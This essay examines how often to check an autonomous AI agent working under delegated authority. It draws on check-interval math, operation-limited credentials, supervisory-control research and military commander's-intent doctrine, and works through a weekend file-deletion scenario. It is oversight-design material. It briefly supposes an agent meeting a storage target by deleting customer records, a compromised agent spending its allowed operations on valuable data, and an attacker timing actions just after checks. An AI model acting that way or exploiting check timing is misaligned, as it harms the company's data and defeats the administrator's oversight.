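Suppose that each check costs c, always finds a failed premise, and lets the administrator put things right. Until then the agent does damage worth L per hour. If rT is small, the chance of a failure during an interval of T hours is about rT. The failure is about equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so the agent then works under a lapsed authorization for T/2 hours on average. The expected loss per interval is rT × L × T/2. Dividing this by T and adding the cost of checking gives the cost per hour:

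c/T + rLT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, at -c/T² + rL/2 = 0, which gives

T = sqrt(2c/(rL))

Suppose each check takes five minutes of the administrator's time at $60 an hour, so that c is $5, and suppose r is 0.02 and L is $100. The best interval between checks is then about 2.2 hours. An agent that does ten times the damage per hour needs a check about every 0.7 hours, which is only roughly three times as often because the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of L.

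With a check every 2.2 hours, the checks and the expected damage each cost about $2.24 an hour, which adds up to about $150 over 33 hours. If nobody checks until the end, the expected damage is about $880. The formula still works well with poor estimates. A fourfold error in r makes the interval twice or half as long as the best one, which raises the hourly cost by only 25%.

Without the assumption that rT is small, the best interval in this example is 2.27 hours instead of 2.24, so the approximation introduces little error. The exact calculation also gives a limit on when periodic checks are worthwhile. The premises last 1/r hours on average after a check, so a check can prevent at most L/r of damage, and if c is larger than that, checks are not worthwhile at any interval. With these costs, that happens when premises last less than three minutes on average. An administrator facing such rapid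 change should either not approve the work in advance or have the agent test the premises as it acts.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily and stops at the next check. Permanently deleting a folder causes all the damage at once, so a check an hour later comes too late to prevent it. For irreversible actions, it is better to compare the cost of a check immediately before the action with the expected loss from acting without one. If the customer records are worth $50,000 and there is a 1.6% chance that somebody has moved such records into the folder since Friday, the expected loss is about $800, so a $5 check is worthwhile. If the folder could only contain files that cost $20 to replace, the expected loss is about 33 cents and the agent can reasonably act without the check. The original model fits better if deleted files remain recoverable for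 a while.

Adding the rates assumes that premises fail independently. But a single event, such as a company reorganization, can change all forty folders at once. That makes the list more likely to stay valid through any given night, but a failure can do much more damage. Common causes are worse when safety depends on two premises not failing together. Suppose that over a weekend there is a 1.6% chance that somebody moves records into the folder and a 3% chance that the backups stop working. If these events are independent, the chance of both is about 0.05%. If one botched data migration causes both, the chance is 1.6%, about thirty times higher.

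An attacker makes r hard to use, because failures no longer come at random times. Someone who can see when the administrator checks will act just afterwards and have the whole interval to do damage, instead of half of it on average. Even if the number of failures stays the same, this doubles the expected damage and shortens the best interval between checks from 2.2 hours to 1.6. The number may also change, since attackers choose targets where they would gain from a failure.

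Checks can also miss a failed premise. If each check detects it with probability q, independently of the others, the agent works under the lapsed authorization for an average of T(1/q - 1/2) hours. This equals the original T/2 when q = 1. When q = 0.5, it is three times as long, and the best interval falls to 1.3 hours. The formula underestimates this time when the same mistake recurs. An administrator who reads the folder names on Saturday evening but never opens the folders will miss the customer records at every check.

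### Hours and actions

So far L has been a fixed amount per hour, but a faster agent can do more damage in the same hour. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, studies this problem for credentials, the digital passes that let software into other systems. Many credentials work for a fixed time, so a copy can remain usable after somebody has revoked the permission behind it. The number of unauthorized operations that can follow is

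agent speed × permission lifetime

In the last minute before a credential expires, a person making one request a second can make 60 requests, while a system running at 10,000 operations a second can perform 600,000 operations. Security engineers who considered a minute's delay harmless were assuming that credentials would be used at human speed.

Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity-management company Okta, proposes a credential that stops working after n operations. Parakhin proves that an agent that has used k operations when its permission is revoked can perform at most n - k more, regardless of its speed. It then has to ask for renewal, and the server refuses. Parakhin compared this method with others in a simulation where an agent updating customer records performed 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and lost its permission at the start.

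| How the agent loses access | Unauthorized operations |
|---|---|
| Credential expires after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Agent checks its permission every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Server sends out a revocation that takes 5 ticks to arrive | 500 |
| Credential expires after 50 operations | 50 |

All ten runs of each method gave identical results because nothing in this scenario was random, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but adds little independent evidence. The 120-fold difference between expiry by time and expiry by count also comes from the limits Parakhin chose. A credential that expired after half a tick would also have allowed 50 operations. The advantage of counting is that the limit still holds if the agent is a hundred times faster than expected.

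The advantage disappeared in a slower scenario, in which ten banking agents each had a 50% chance of acting in any tick. A limit of 60 operations per credential allowed 32.3 unauthorized operations on average, against 29.9 for a time limit and 14.9 for a revocation sent by the server. The time limit did well partly because it happened to expire only 20 ticks after the revocation. Renewals also add overhead, which Parakhin puts at 2% for a limit of 50 operations and 10% for a limit of 10 if each renewal takes one tick.

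*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) uses Parakhin's result to argue against checking permission only when a job starts, because the agent may later open data that has since been restricted. Checking at every access avoids this, but may stop the job halfway and leave work to undo. Checking on completion can keep a forbidden report from reaching its reader, but it wastes the computing if permission is denied and comes too late to prevent a deletion. Tallam recommends checking at access with a limit on operations, and treats time-based revocation as the wrong design for autonomous agents. That seems too sweeping, because a sixty-second credential does little harm if the agent acts only once a minute.

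Parakhin acknowledges that limiting the number of operations does not limit what they do. A compromised agent could use its 50 operations on the most valuable records, and revoking its access would not remove what it had already read. The limit forces the agent to ask for renewal, but how much that helps depends on what whoever answers the request knows. The model also depends on somebody having withdrawn the permission. Nobody had done so in the weekend clean-up, so the server would have renewed the agent's credential every 50 deletions all the way to the customer records.

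Hours also matter when actions are counted. Suppose each action under a lapsed authorization costs $1, the agent takes v actions per hour, and c and r are as before. The check-interval formula then gives T = sqrt(2c/(rv)) in hours, or vT = sqrt(2cv/r) in actions. At 100 actions an hour, the best interval is 2.2 hours, or about 224 actions. At 10,000 an hour, it is 13 minutes, or about 2,240 actions. The faster agent needs checks ten times as often by the clock, but it can take ten times as many actions between them because colleagues have less time to change anything while it works. A limit in actions caps the damage from one lapse, but the chance of a lapse still depends mostly on hours, so someone authorizing a fast agent would reasonably set limits in both actions and hours.

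### Sheridan's supervisor

The problem of how often to check a process is much older than AI agents. In 1970 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a procedure for deciding how long a supervisor should wait between readings. The supervisor takes a reading, resets the controls using the best information available, and leaves them alone until the next reading. The best interval maximizes the payoff minus the cost of the readings.

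The calculation takes place before the supervisor has seen the next reading. For each value the reading might have, one works out the best control setting and how much it can be expected to earn as time passes. One then averages these payoffs according to how likely the values are, a method that statisticians call preposterior analysis. The expected payoff is highest just after a reading and declines as the reading ages, until the supervisor does no better than someone who knows only the process's long-run behaviour. The best interval T is the one with the highest value of

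(average expected payoff over T) - (cost of a reading)/T

The failure-rate model treats a premise as either true or false. Sheridan's approach also covers information that gradually becomes less useful, such as Friday's figure for the company's free space. But it requires more inputs, because someone has to assign a value to each combination of setting and circumstance and know how the process tends to change.

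People do not automatically find the best interval. In *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), participants worked at their own pace to predict a signal that varied randomly but had some continuity from one moment to the next. Their score combined a penalty for sampling with the squared error of their predictions. They tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when these were optimal, and some behaved as if following the best strategy for a signal with different properties.

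Participants in that experiment tended to look too often. The same bias can't be assumed in someone who has gone home for the weekend. The participants had nothing else to do, and they could learn how the signal behaved because a fixed statistical process generated it. The experiment does show that people can time their checks badly even when the process is stable and there is an explicit penalty for looking.

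### How long a robot can be left alone

In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University asked how long a robot could work usefully without attention. Olsen and Goodrich call this the robot's neglect tolerance in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They plot the robot's current effectiveness against the time since its user last attended to it, and set a minimum acceptable level. The neglect time is how long it takes for effectiveness to fall below that level.

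Olsen and Goodrich's simplest example is a robot that travels in whatever compass direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, where it stops and waits. On any one trip, its effectiveness is constant until it stops, then drops to zero. If the distance to an obstacle varies, average effectiveness over many trips declines along a smooth curve. P(T) is the same kind of average, since a particular authorization has either lapsed or not. Olsen and Goodrich also note that enlarging the robot's world does not change the curve if obstacle density stays the same, but that packing the obstacles closer together does, even if the trip does not get longer.

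The robot's speed also affects neglect time, since a slower robot takes longer to reach the next tree but travels no further on one instruction. Because the trees do not move, distance is a better measure than time of how useful an instruction is to this robot.

Neglect tolerance matters because it allows one person to run several robots. If IE is the time a user spends instructing a robot and NT is the time it then works acceptably alone, the number of robots one person can manage, which Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out, is

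(IE + NT)/IE

One person can supervise up to ten robots, a fan-out of ten, if each needs one minute of instruction for every nine minutes of work. By the same arithmetic, an administrator who checks each agent for five minutes every 2.2 hours could in theory supervise 27 agents. If each agent did ten times the damage per hour, it would need more frequent checks, which would reduce the number to nine. These are upper limits, because several agents may need attention at once and the administrator has to remember what each is doing. Olsen and Goodrich expect that having to remember this will increase the effort per robot as the number of robots rises. They also warn that a robot that can be left alone for longer may need more complicated instructions, which can cancel the gain.

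The time a user spends instructing a robot is hard to measure because much of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* calculates this interaction effort from how long a robot stays active and how many robots a user keeps going. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) give the user a secondary task alongside the robot and look for neglect times that balance the user's workload against the robot's performance. They use the results to find the largest team one person can manage and to predict how a team will perform. These predictions rest on "certain independence assumptions", which a common cause of failure could violate. An earlier paper, *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* by Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, compared such predictions with what happened when one user guided three robots through an exploration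 and goal-finding mission.

These measures track how long a robot remains useful, but an agent can still score well on them after its authorization has lapsed. Olsen and Goodrich describe a version of this problem in which a robot approaches its target at full speed while heading into a dead end. Its current effectiveness looks excellent, but a user who can see the whole map often steps in before the robot detects any trouble. The simple robot also fails safely because it stops at a tree, whereas the clean-up agent meets no obstacle when the customer records arrive. It deletes as quickly on Sunday as on Friday, so a neglect curve based on deletions per hour would show no decline.

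### Reconsidering a plan while the world changes

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simulation to test Bratman's argument that plans should resist reconsideration. An agent moved around a grid with obstacles and scored points by reaching holes that appeared and later vanished. Kinny and Georgeff measured its effectiveness as the share of available points it scored. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to make a plan. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before making another, while a "cautious" one replanned after every step.

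The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because most of its plans were still good when it finished them, while the cautious agent lost time rechecking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agent could pull ahead, because the bold one kept walking towards holes that had disappeared. But if making a new plan took a long time, frequent replanning could hurt performance more than the outdated plans it prevented. The check-interval formula has the same structure, with planning time in place of c and the world's rate of change in place of r.

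Kinny and Georgeff varied the speed of the world separately from the agent's replanning, so their results distinguish the effects of changed circumstances from those of elapsed time, which field evidence rarely does. A plan length that was safe in a slow world did poorly in a fast one. But the agent's goal, earning points by reaching holes, was known and never changed, so only its route could go out of date. A wrong route lost it some points but never destroyed anything, and the agent did not have to guess an absent person's wishes. Later experiments on AI agents come closer to that last difficulty by withholding a clarification until part of the work is done and measuring the value lost.

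Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that replanned in response to particular events. An agent that kept to its plan but reconsidered when its target hole disappeared did better than one that ignored the disappearance. Detecting the disappearance took far less computation than making a new plan at every step. The clean-up agent could do the same by comparing each folder with Friday's record just before deleting it. This check would miss a change nobody thought to watch for, such as a colleague beginning to depend on a folder whose contents stayed the same.

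## How military doctrine conveys intent for situations the commander cannot foresee

An agent that checks for particular changes will miss the ones nobody thought to list. Armies try to prepare for such changes by telling subordinates what an order is for, so they can work out what to do when the order no longer fits the situation. The Prussian army developed this practice in the nineteenth century, when a general's orders could be out of date by the time they arrived.

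### From Moltke to the US Army

Helmuth von Moltke the elder, chief of the Prussian General Staff from 1857, told commanders of large units in his 1869 instructions to order no more than was absolutely necessary and to "avoid planning beyond the situations one can foresee". He warned that detailed orders reaching far ahead seldom succeed completely. *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) quotes the passage from Daniel Hughes's English edition.

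Moltke did not say how many hours ahead a commander can foresee, because that depends on the situation and on how much detail the order contains. He divided the work by rank, so that the highest commanders give short, general orders, the next level down adds the precision it needs, and officers on the spot give the last details in spoken orders. When the troops act, the purpose may be days old, but someone has settled the details recently. In the failure-rate model, the highest commander's order lasts longer because it depends on fewer premises.

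Moltke had argued this since 1858, when the volume and detail of the orders in a staff war game appalled him. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* quotes his rule that an order should contain only what the subordinate "cannot determine on his own". The drill regulations of 1888 applied the idea to small units. A battalion commander gave each company a mission and intervened directly only when an obvious misunderstanding or mistake threatened to take the battle in the wrong direction. German officers came to call this approach Auftragstaktik, literally "mission tactics".

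When events had made an order obsolete, the 1906 regulations gave the subordinate a duty to depart from it and report the departure, and full responsibility for doing so. Sonnenberger, a German lieutenant colonel, describes the modern version of this rule, which applies after a "fundamental change in the situation". Such a change occurs when the conditions or assumptions behind a mission no longer hold, which is very close to a lapsed authorization. Officers ask whether the commander would have given the same mission if the commander had known how things would develop. They may depart from the mission only if they must act quickly and cannot get a decision in time, and their action must still serve the commander's intent.

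Agency law applies almost the same test, but a legal agent who should see that the principal would no longer agree loses the authority to act, while a German officer in that position may do something else that serves the commander's purpose. The 1906 regulations treated failing to act as worse than choosing the wrong action. That makes sense in battle, where the enemy can exploit a delay, but not in the weekend clean-up, where leaving a folder alone until Monday only uses some disk space.

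The US Army's 1905 field regulations similarly told officers to avoid detailed instructions if the situation might change before an order arrived. The Army added commander's intent to its main operations manual in 1982 and formally adopted the term mission command in 2012. *Mission Command* (2019) replaced the 2012 edition because the term had come to mean too many things: a philosophy, a group of staff tasks, and the people and equipment of a headquarters. The 2019 manual restored "command and control" as the general term for exercising authority and defined mission command as the Army's approach to it, in which subordinates make decisions to the extent "appropriate to the situation". It also added competence to the principles of mission command and tells commanders to adjust their control to factors such as the unit's training, the level of trust, the risk, and any legal or ethical ambiguity.

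### The order, step by step

A US Army order first describes the situation, which puts some of the order's premises in writing, and then states the mission: who is to do what, when, where and why. The commander's intent gives the wider purpose and the end state, meaning the conditions that should exist when the operation ends. It may also include a few key tasks for the force as a whole. The Army wants soldiers two levels down to remember the intent easily, and considers anything longer than a brief paragraph probably too long. The intent should stay valid longer than any other part of the order because it depends least on how the operation unfolds.

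Limits restrict how subordinates may carry out the mission, for example by setting a boundary they must not cross or reserving a decision for the commander. Subordinates apply a limit when they act, so it can protect against changes that nobody predicted. But limits also depend on assumptions, so a boundary that keeps troops away from a village does not protect the villagers once they have fled across it.

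Immediately after receiving an order, subordinates give a confirmation brief, in which they explain the commander's intent and their own tasks as they understand them. This lets the commander correct misunderstandings within minutes, but it doesn't show how circumstances will change.

In a backbrief, subordinates who have made their own plans tell the commander how they will carry out the order. In April 1864, for example, Ulysses S. Grant told William Sherman to break up a Confederate army, left the method to him and asked for his plan. Sherman replied within a week, adding that he would keep the enemy too busy to send troops against Grant. From such a reply, the commander can tell whether the subordinate understands the purpose of the operation. A backbrief also shortens the lead time, because the commander approves the plan on the day they hear it, using what they have learned since giving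 the order.

The order also lists information that subordinates must report at once, which the Army calls the commander's critical information requirements. These reports reduce how long an order stays in force after a premise has failed, because the commander hears as soon as a message can get through instead of at the next scheduled check. They do not shorten the lead time. The list covers only what somebody foresaw. Sonnenberger notes that an earlier US manual also told subordinates to look for "exceptional information", meaning facts the commander would have put on the list if anyone had anticipated them. The 2012 doctrine no longer defined the term.

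A decision point is a place or event at which the commander expects to have to choose. For example, the commander may wait until the leading unit nears a river before choosing where to cross. The lead time for that choice is short even if the rest of the order is a week old. Unlike an agent at a checkpoint, the unit need not stop while the commander decides.

Commanders also prepare alternatives. A branch is an option for changing the plan during the operation, such as using a ford if the enemy destroys the bridge. A sequel sets out what to do after a success or failure. A commander may write the ford branch on Monday for use on Thursday, but the authority to use it takes effect only if someone at the river sees on Thursday that the bridge is gone.

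A fragmentary order amends the plan without repeating all of it. The changed instructions are issued closer to the time of action, while the rest still date from the original order. After several amendments, the recipient may have trouble working out which instructions still apply.

These later messages might never get through. In a 1907 text that Tactical Notebook's *Commander's Intent* presents in English, an officer named Spohn advised commanders to write every order as if the messenger carrying a revision would never arrive. The administrator who leaves on Friday evening is in much the same position as those commanders.

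### An order for the weekend clean-up

The administrator could give the clean-up agent an order in this form:

> **Situation:** The shared storage is nearly full. Colleagues who don't know about this job may use it this weekend. **Mission:** Delete the old test data in the forty marked folders by 6 a.m. on Monday, so that staff have room to save their work. **Intent:** On Monday, staff should find free space and everything they still need. If you can't achieve both, keep the files, even if that leaves the job half done. **Limits:** Delete nothing outside the forty folders. Just before deleting a folder, compare it with Friday's list, and leave it alone if anything has changed. Ask before touching the finance department's files. **Report at once:** Call the duty phone if a folder has changed or the backups have failed. **Decision point:** Stop at the end of the list. I will decide whether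 to delete anything else. **Alternatives:** If a folder has changed, go on to the next. If the backups have failed, stop deleting until I reply.

Before leaving, the administrator asks the agent for a backbrief. The agent might reply that it will compare each folder's total size with its size on Friday. That check would miss a file replaced by another of the same size, so the administrator adds an instruction to compare the folders file by file. The administrator can make this correction in a minute on Friday, whereas nobody would be awake to make it on Sunday.

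| Change during the weekend | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|
| A colleague moves customer records into a marked folder | Yes. The comparison reveals the new files, so the agent skips the folder and calls the duty phone. |
| The backups stop working | Yes, provided the agent can see whether they are working. |
| A colleague's large upload fills the space that the agent has freed | Partly. The agent can tell that staff will lack room on Monday, but it may not delete anything outside the list. |
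| A colleague sets up a program that reads an old file in a marked folder | Only through the intent. Staff now need the file, but its contents have not changed. |
| A lawsuit obliges the company to preserve all its old data | No. The agent has no way of learning about the lawsuit. |

The stated intent matters most when a program starts reading an old file. None of the limits mention such programs, but the intent gives an agent that happens to see the program in a log a reason to leave the file alone. If the agent sees nothing unusual, the intent does not help. In the case of the upload, the limits prevent the agent from taking the initiative that the German army would expect of an officer. The administrator accepted this by writing that a half-finished job was better than a loss.

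The lawsuit calls for a fragmentary order, but the company's lawyers don't know about the agent, and the administrator may not hear from them until Monday. No wording of Friday's order fully solves this. The company could keep a list of running agents and who can stop them, which the lawyers could consult when they send out the notice to preserve data.

### Critics and defenders

In *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process* (2018), Milan Vego, a professor at the US Naval War College, argues that the American services' intent statements are too wordy and resemble lists of tasks. The services also disagree on what an intent should contain. The Navy asked for a purpose, a method and an end state, while the Marine Corps made the end state optional. The Army's planning procedure made the intent the fifteenth of eighteen steps in mission analysis, which Vego calls almost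 an afterthought. Vego would limit the intent to four or five sentences describing the military end state, because tasks and methods restrict what subordinates can do when the plan fails. Each added method also depends on another assumption that can prove wrong.

The 2019 manual still allows key tasks because subordinates can use them to keep their efforts directed at the end state when the plan no longer fits. Commanders also explain the purpose of each task. Leaving out the purpose would be risky with an AI agent. "Storage 20% free by Monday" is a clear end state, but an agent could reach it by deleting customer records. Without a stated purpose, the administrator would have to list everything the agent should keep, much of which one sentence about the purpose would cover. Vego's objection to including methods is more persuasive, since an instruction about which deletion command to use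 could be useless by Sunday.

A second criticism is that the Army does not practise its own doctrine. In The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads*, the Army officer Ryan Orsini welcomes the 2019 manual but regrets that it does not address an increasingly detailed style of command. He writes that in Iraq and Afghanistan the Army spread its units out but centralized command in practice as it pursued near-perfect information. Better communications let headquarters intervene more often, and subordinates who expect intervention may stop believing they have the independence they were promised. They may then hesitate when an enemy cuts the connection and they need to act alone.

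Defenders can reply that some operations require detailed control. The manual's example is an air assault, in which the flight and landing need precise timing but the fighting afterwards needs less detailed direction. Orsini also accepts that centralization is sometimes essential. A unit that seizes a local opportunity may be following its original guidance without knowing that the wider situation has changed. The commander's intent does not solve this problem, because headquarters has the new information and the unit does not, just as the lawyers are the ones who know about the lawsuit.

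The German record is also a poor standard for judging the Americans. David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* reviews Marco Sigg's research on how German commanders behaved between 1869 and 1945. In three Second World War divisions, lower-level officers seldom acted independently. A 1944 training document put the balance at 95% adherence to orders and 5% deviation. Better communications and commanders who led from the front had reduced the need for independence. Stahel cautions that these divisions were mostly fighting defensive battles on the Eastern Front. Senior commanders, by contrast, often went beyond their orders out of ambition or rivalry, and some justified this by claiming to follow orders "to destroy the enemy". A broadly stated purpose helps a loyal subordinate when the plan fails, but subordinates can also use it to justify almost any action.

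### What a subordinate needs

An intent statement can be short because the reader already knows so much. American officers learn the same doctrine and terms, so a commander need not explain what it means to delay an enemy. Commanders also learn from experience whose judgment they can rely on, and the manual expects them to delegate more to people who have shown competence. Subordinates must trust the commander too, because they are readier to act if they believe the commander will support them afterwards. Newly assembled units lack this personal knowledge and have to start from common training. The US Army also describes shared understanding as "perishable", so commanders and subordinates must keep talking to maintain it. A good intent statement may therefore become less reliable during a long silence, even if its wording still fits the situation.

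Under the 1906 regulations, German officers who departed from an obsolete order knew they would have to defend the decision, so they had reason to check that the situation had really changed.

### Machines as subordinates

Nichols's 2026 proposal to treat agents as subordinates would apply this practice directly to software. Annett and Giordano (2026) would reserve more decisions for people, with human checkpoints at defined thresholds of escalation that work much like decision points. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reports that a memo of October 1 directed the Army's vice chief of staff to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Creating the command does not settle how officers should word orders for the machines. The US Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance from the same month, says that constant observation and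 deadlier weapons shorten the time for decisions, which adds to the pressure to delegate. But it still calls war a human contest of wills and soldiers the Army's decisive advantage.

An AI agent has some advantages as a recipient of intent. Its model has learned from a vast amount of text, so the administrator need not explain what test data are or why companies keep customer records. An agent can produce a backbrief in seconds, while an officer needs hours, so the administrator could ask for a new one every time the order changes. The administrator could also run the agent many times on a copy of the storage, changing one circumstance each time to see which changes it notices, which a general cannot do with an officer. These rehearsals could teach the administrator some of what commanders usually learn about a subordinate over years of working together.

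However, the agent cannot learn from general knowledge that one colleague often leaves important files in the wrong place, which a human assistant might have learned in a month. Installing a new version of the model may also change the agent's competence, which would make the earlier rehearsals weaker evidence. A convincing backbrief on Friday shows that the agent can explain the intent while the order is in front of it, but by Sunday compaction may have removed the sentence that ranks keeping files above freeing space, unless the harness resends the order at every step.

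The lack of accountability is harder to make up for, since the threat of punishment gives an agent no reason to be careful about departing from an order. Developers can train it to be careful, and people can examine its logs to see what it did, but neither makes it answerable for a bad decision. The company can still rely on an agent that has performed well in tests, but this reliance is narrower than the trust between officers, who can hold each other to their obligations.

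The administrator can use much of the military procedure without settling whether an agent deserves that trust. Software outside the model can block deletions beyond the forty folders, send the required reports and stop the run at a decision point. Intent is harder to enforce because the agent has to judge what the administrator would want. While that judgment is uncertain, the administrator can let the agent use the intent as a reason to hold back or ask, but not as permission to exceed its limits. This gives the agent less freedom than a German officer had in 1906, which will sometimes cause problems for the company. For example, if a colleague's upload fills the storage on Saturday and nobody answers the duty phone, staff will have no room to save their work on Monday.

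## Historical cases of orders overtaken by events

Historians can often date both an order and the event that overtook it, so past campaigns allow a rough comparison between the effects of an order's age and those of changed circumstances. Five cases from 1805 to 2003 cover lead times from about a minute to several months.

### Nelson's memorandum, 1805

On 9 October 1805, Horatio Nelson sent his second in command, Cuthbert Collingwood, a secret memorandum on how he meant to fight the French and Spanish fleet then in Cadiz. His captains received copies, and the National Maritime Museum's *Trafalgar memorandum signed by Nelson* is the one addressed to Edward Codrington of the Orion. The fleets fought off Cape Trafalgar twelve days later, on 21 October.

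Nelson's plan, as printed in *Letters and Dispatches of Horatio Nelson*, was for forty British ships of the line, the largest warships of the time, to fight forty-six enemy ships. Collingwood's column would cut through the enemy's line at about the twelfth ship from the rear, and Nelson would attack the centre. Collingwood would have "the entire direction of his Line" once he knew Nelson's intentions. Nelson would at first leave the enemy's leading ships alone, and the plan depended on their taking too long to turn back and help the others. He also covered several variations, such as the enemy turning away. If captains could not see or understand his signals, his rule was that no captain could "do very wrong if he places his Ship alongside that of an Enemy".

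Much had changed by 21 October. Nelson had 27 ships of the line against 33, without the separate advanced squadron of eight that the memorandum proposed. The enemy reversed course that morning, and the wind was so light that the leading British ships were under fire for a long time before they could reply. Collingwood broke the line somewhat further forward than planned. Even so, according to a note in *Nelson's Letters and Dispatches*, Captain George Hope of the Defence wrote on his copy of the memorandum that Nelson had attacked "agreeable to these Instructions". The British captured or destroyed eighteen ships and lost none, though Nelson himself died. The plan's most important assumption held, because the enemy's leading ships turned back too late to affect the outcome.

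Nelson was out of touch for less than twelve days. He had frigates watching Cadiz and told their commander, Henry Blackwood, that he never wanted to go more than 48 hours without news. On the morning of the battle, he saw the enemy for himself and signalled the attack. Only the captains' understanding of how he meant to fight and Collingwood's freedom to run his own column had to last the full twelve days. Nelson had told Collingwood that the plan went only "as far as a man dare venture to guess" about the enemy's position.

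### The German right wing, 1914

In August 1914 the German army sent its strongest forces, the right wing, through Belgium to get around the French left. Alexander von Kluck's First Army marched on the outside of the wing, next to Karl von Bülow's Second Army. Their commander was Helmuth von Moltke the younger, nephew of the Moltke who had warned against planning beyond what one can foresee. He directed them from Luxembourg, more than 200 kilometres away, by radio messages that were often slow to arrive.

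On the evening of 2 September, Moltke ordered the right wing to drive the French south-east, away from Paris. Kluck's First Army was to follow Bülow's Second Army and protect the flank. When the order reached Kluck that night, he was already about a day's march ahead of Bülow. To obey, he would have had to halt and let the French get away. He pursued the order's purpose instead and crossed the Marne on 3 September, leaving a single weak corps to guard the side facing Paris. On 4 September he told headquarters that he could not carry out the order as written.

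Meanwhile the French commander, Joseph Joffre, had been moving troops by rail from the eastern end of his front to form a new army near Paris. Moltke recognized the danger and ordered both German armies to turn to face the city, but Kluck received the order only on the morning of 5 September, with most of his troops still heading south. That day the new French army ran into Kluck's flank guard. He pulled his other corps back to meet the French, which opened a gap of thirty kilometres or more between him and Bülow. British and French troops advanced into the gap, and on 9 September the Germans began to retreat, having lost their chance of a quick victory in the west.

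Kluck did roughly what the 1906 regulations asked of an officer with an obsolete order. He kept to the commander's purpose and reported that he was departing from the order. But he did not know how strong the French near Paris had become, and he dropped the part of the order that would have protected him. Moltke's order was already unworkable when it arrived, and its purpose rested on the mistaken belief that the French were beaten.

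The retreat raised a different problem, because Moltke and his envoy disagreed about what Moltke had authorized only a day before. On 8 September Moltke sent a staff officer, Richard Hentsch, to visit the armies with spoken instructions that nobody wrote down. About a day later Hentsch told First Army to withdraw. He maintained that Moltke had given him full power to do so, while Moltke held that Hentsch was only to coordinate a retreat if one had already begun. An army inquiry cleared Hentsch in 1917, after Moltke's death.

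### Dayan's brigades in Sinai, 1956

Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, liked to give a commander a destination, a route and a deadline, and to warn him not to ask for reinforcements. He issued the final orders for the invasion of Sinai in late October 1956, and the fighting lasted from 29 October to 5 November.

In one of those orders, Dayan told Southern Command to keep its main armoured brigade out of the fighting until 31 October. Israel had secretly agreed with Britain and France that they would intervene after an Israeli attack, and Dayan wanted the first moves to look like a limited raid. Southern Command's commander, Assaf Simhoni, did not want to rely on others to act and sent the brigade in a day early. Dayan was furious, but the brigade's scouts had found an unguarded pass leading behind the Egyptian defences, and he let it continue.

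Elsewhere, the brigades operated so independently that they lacked a clear picture of one another. One brigade looked on while two others fought for an objective. After the Egyptians had withdrawn from positions near Abu Ageila, tanks of one Israeli brigade fired on those of another, mistaking them for the enemy. Israel still captured nearly all of Sinai in about a week. Dayan later blamed the mishaps on too much improvisation and a lack of strong control.

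The orders were only days old, and the purpose of reaching the canal zone remained valid throughout, but the positions of the other Israeli units changed by the hour. Each brigade commander needed to know those positions to use his freedom safely, and Dayan's method did little to provide that information. An administrator who sets several agents to work on the same storage, each with its own goal, would face a similar problem.

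### The air tasking orders of 1991

During the Gulf War, planners in Riyadh issued a daily air tasking order that gave each air unit its targets, times and supporting aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) describes how they produced each order over three days. On the first day, they chose targets for the day after next. Overnight, a second team selected aiming points and grouped the aircraft, and on the second day a third team added call signs and refuelling tankers. They aimed to send out the order at six that evening. It took effect at five the next morning and lasted 24 hours, so crews flew their sorties 11 to 35 hours after its scheduled release.

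Planners had spent five months preparing the orders for the first two days of the war and had sent them to the units by courier. The survey counts no changes on the first day and only 68, among 2,900 planned sorties, on the second. The first day's count is less reliable because officers began logging changes only with the second day's order. Charles Horner, the general in charge of the air campaign, stopped his staff from scripting a third day in full because he wanted them to learn to react before they became too attached to their plans.

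On the third day there were 449 changes to 2,441 planned sorties. On the fifth there were 975 changes to 2,286 planned sorties, or 43%, and bad weather caused about 400 of those changes. Over the whole campaign there were 22,942 changes to 116,818 planned sorties, about 20%. These figures are estimates. They include sorties planners added that were never in the published order, and miss some changes planners made by telephone.

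The oldest plans had the fewest changes, partly because there were no damage reports to act on before the first bombs fell and the planners had concentrated on fixed targets such as command centres and airfields. The low count also reflects a decision not to alter the plan. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, units would have flown it largely as written even if several aircraft had collided with tankers. It is also debatable how old these orders were, since they became orders to attack only on 16 January, the day before the first strikes.

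The figures for the later days give a rough value for r, the failure rate in the mathematical model of premises. About 21% of sorties from the third day onwards had a logged change, and the average sortie flew about 23 hours after the order was published. If every change meant that a premise had failed, r would be about 1% per hour, and half of the sorties in an order would need changing within three days. Counting only changes of target and time gives about 0.4% per hour. Neither figure measures how fast the war changed, because planners also altered orders to seize opportunities or correct their own mistakes.

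Some of the changes themselves did harm. On 21 January, the fifth day, planners worked through at least five versions of the attack plan for a group of F-16s and a group of eight F-111 bombers. The published order assigned the F-16s targets around Baghdad, and a later version of the plan assigned them two airfields in western Iraq. The crews attacked a third set of targets, which matched an entry in the change log. Planners had also assigned the same escorts to both groups, although the groups' targets in the early drafts were 200 miles and eleven hours apart. Only two of the F-111s released their weapons on target. Four turned back for lack of tankers and two because of equipment faults. Afterwards, the planners' records listed forty F-16s as having attacked the airfield assigned to the F-111s, but the F-16 group had contained only 24 aircraft and had gone elsewhere.

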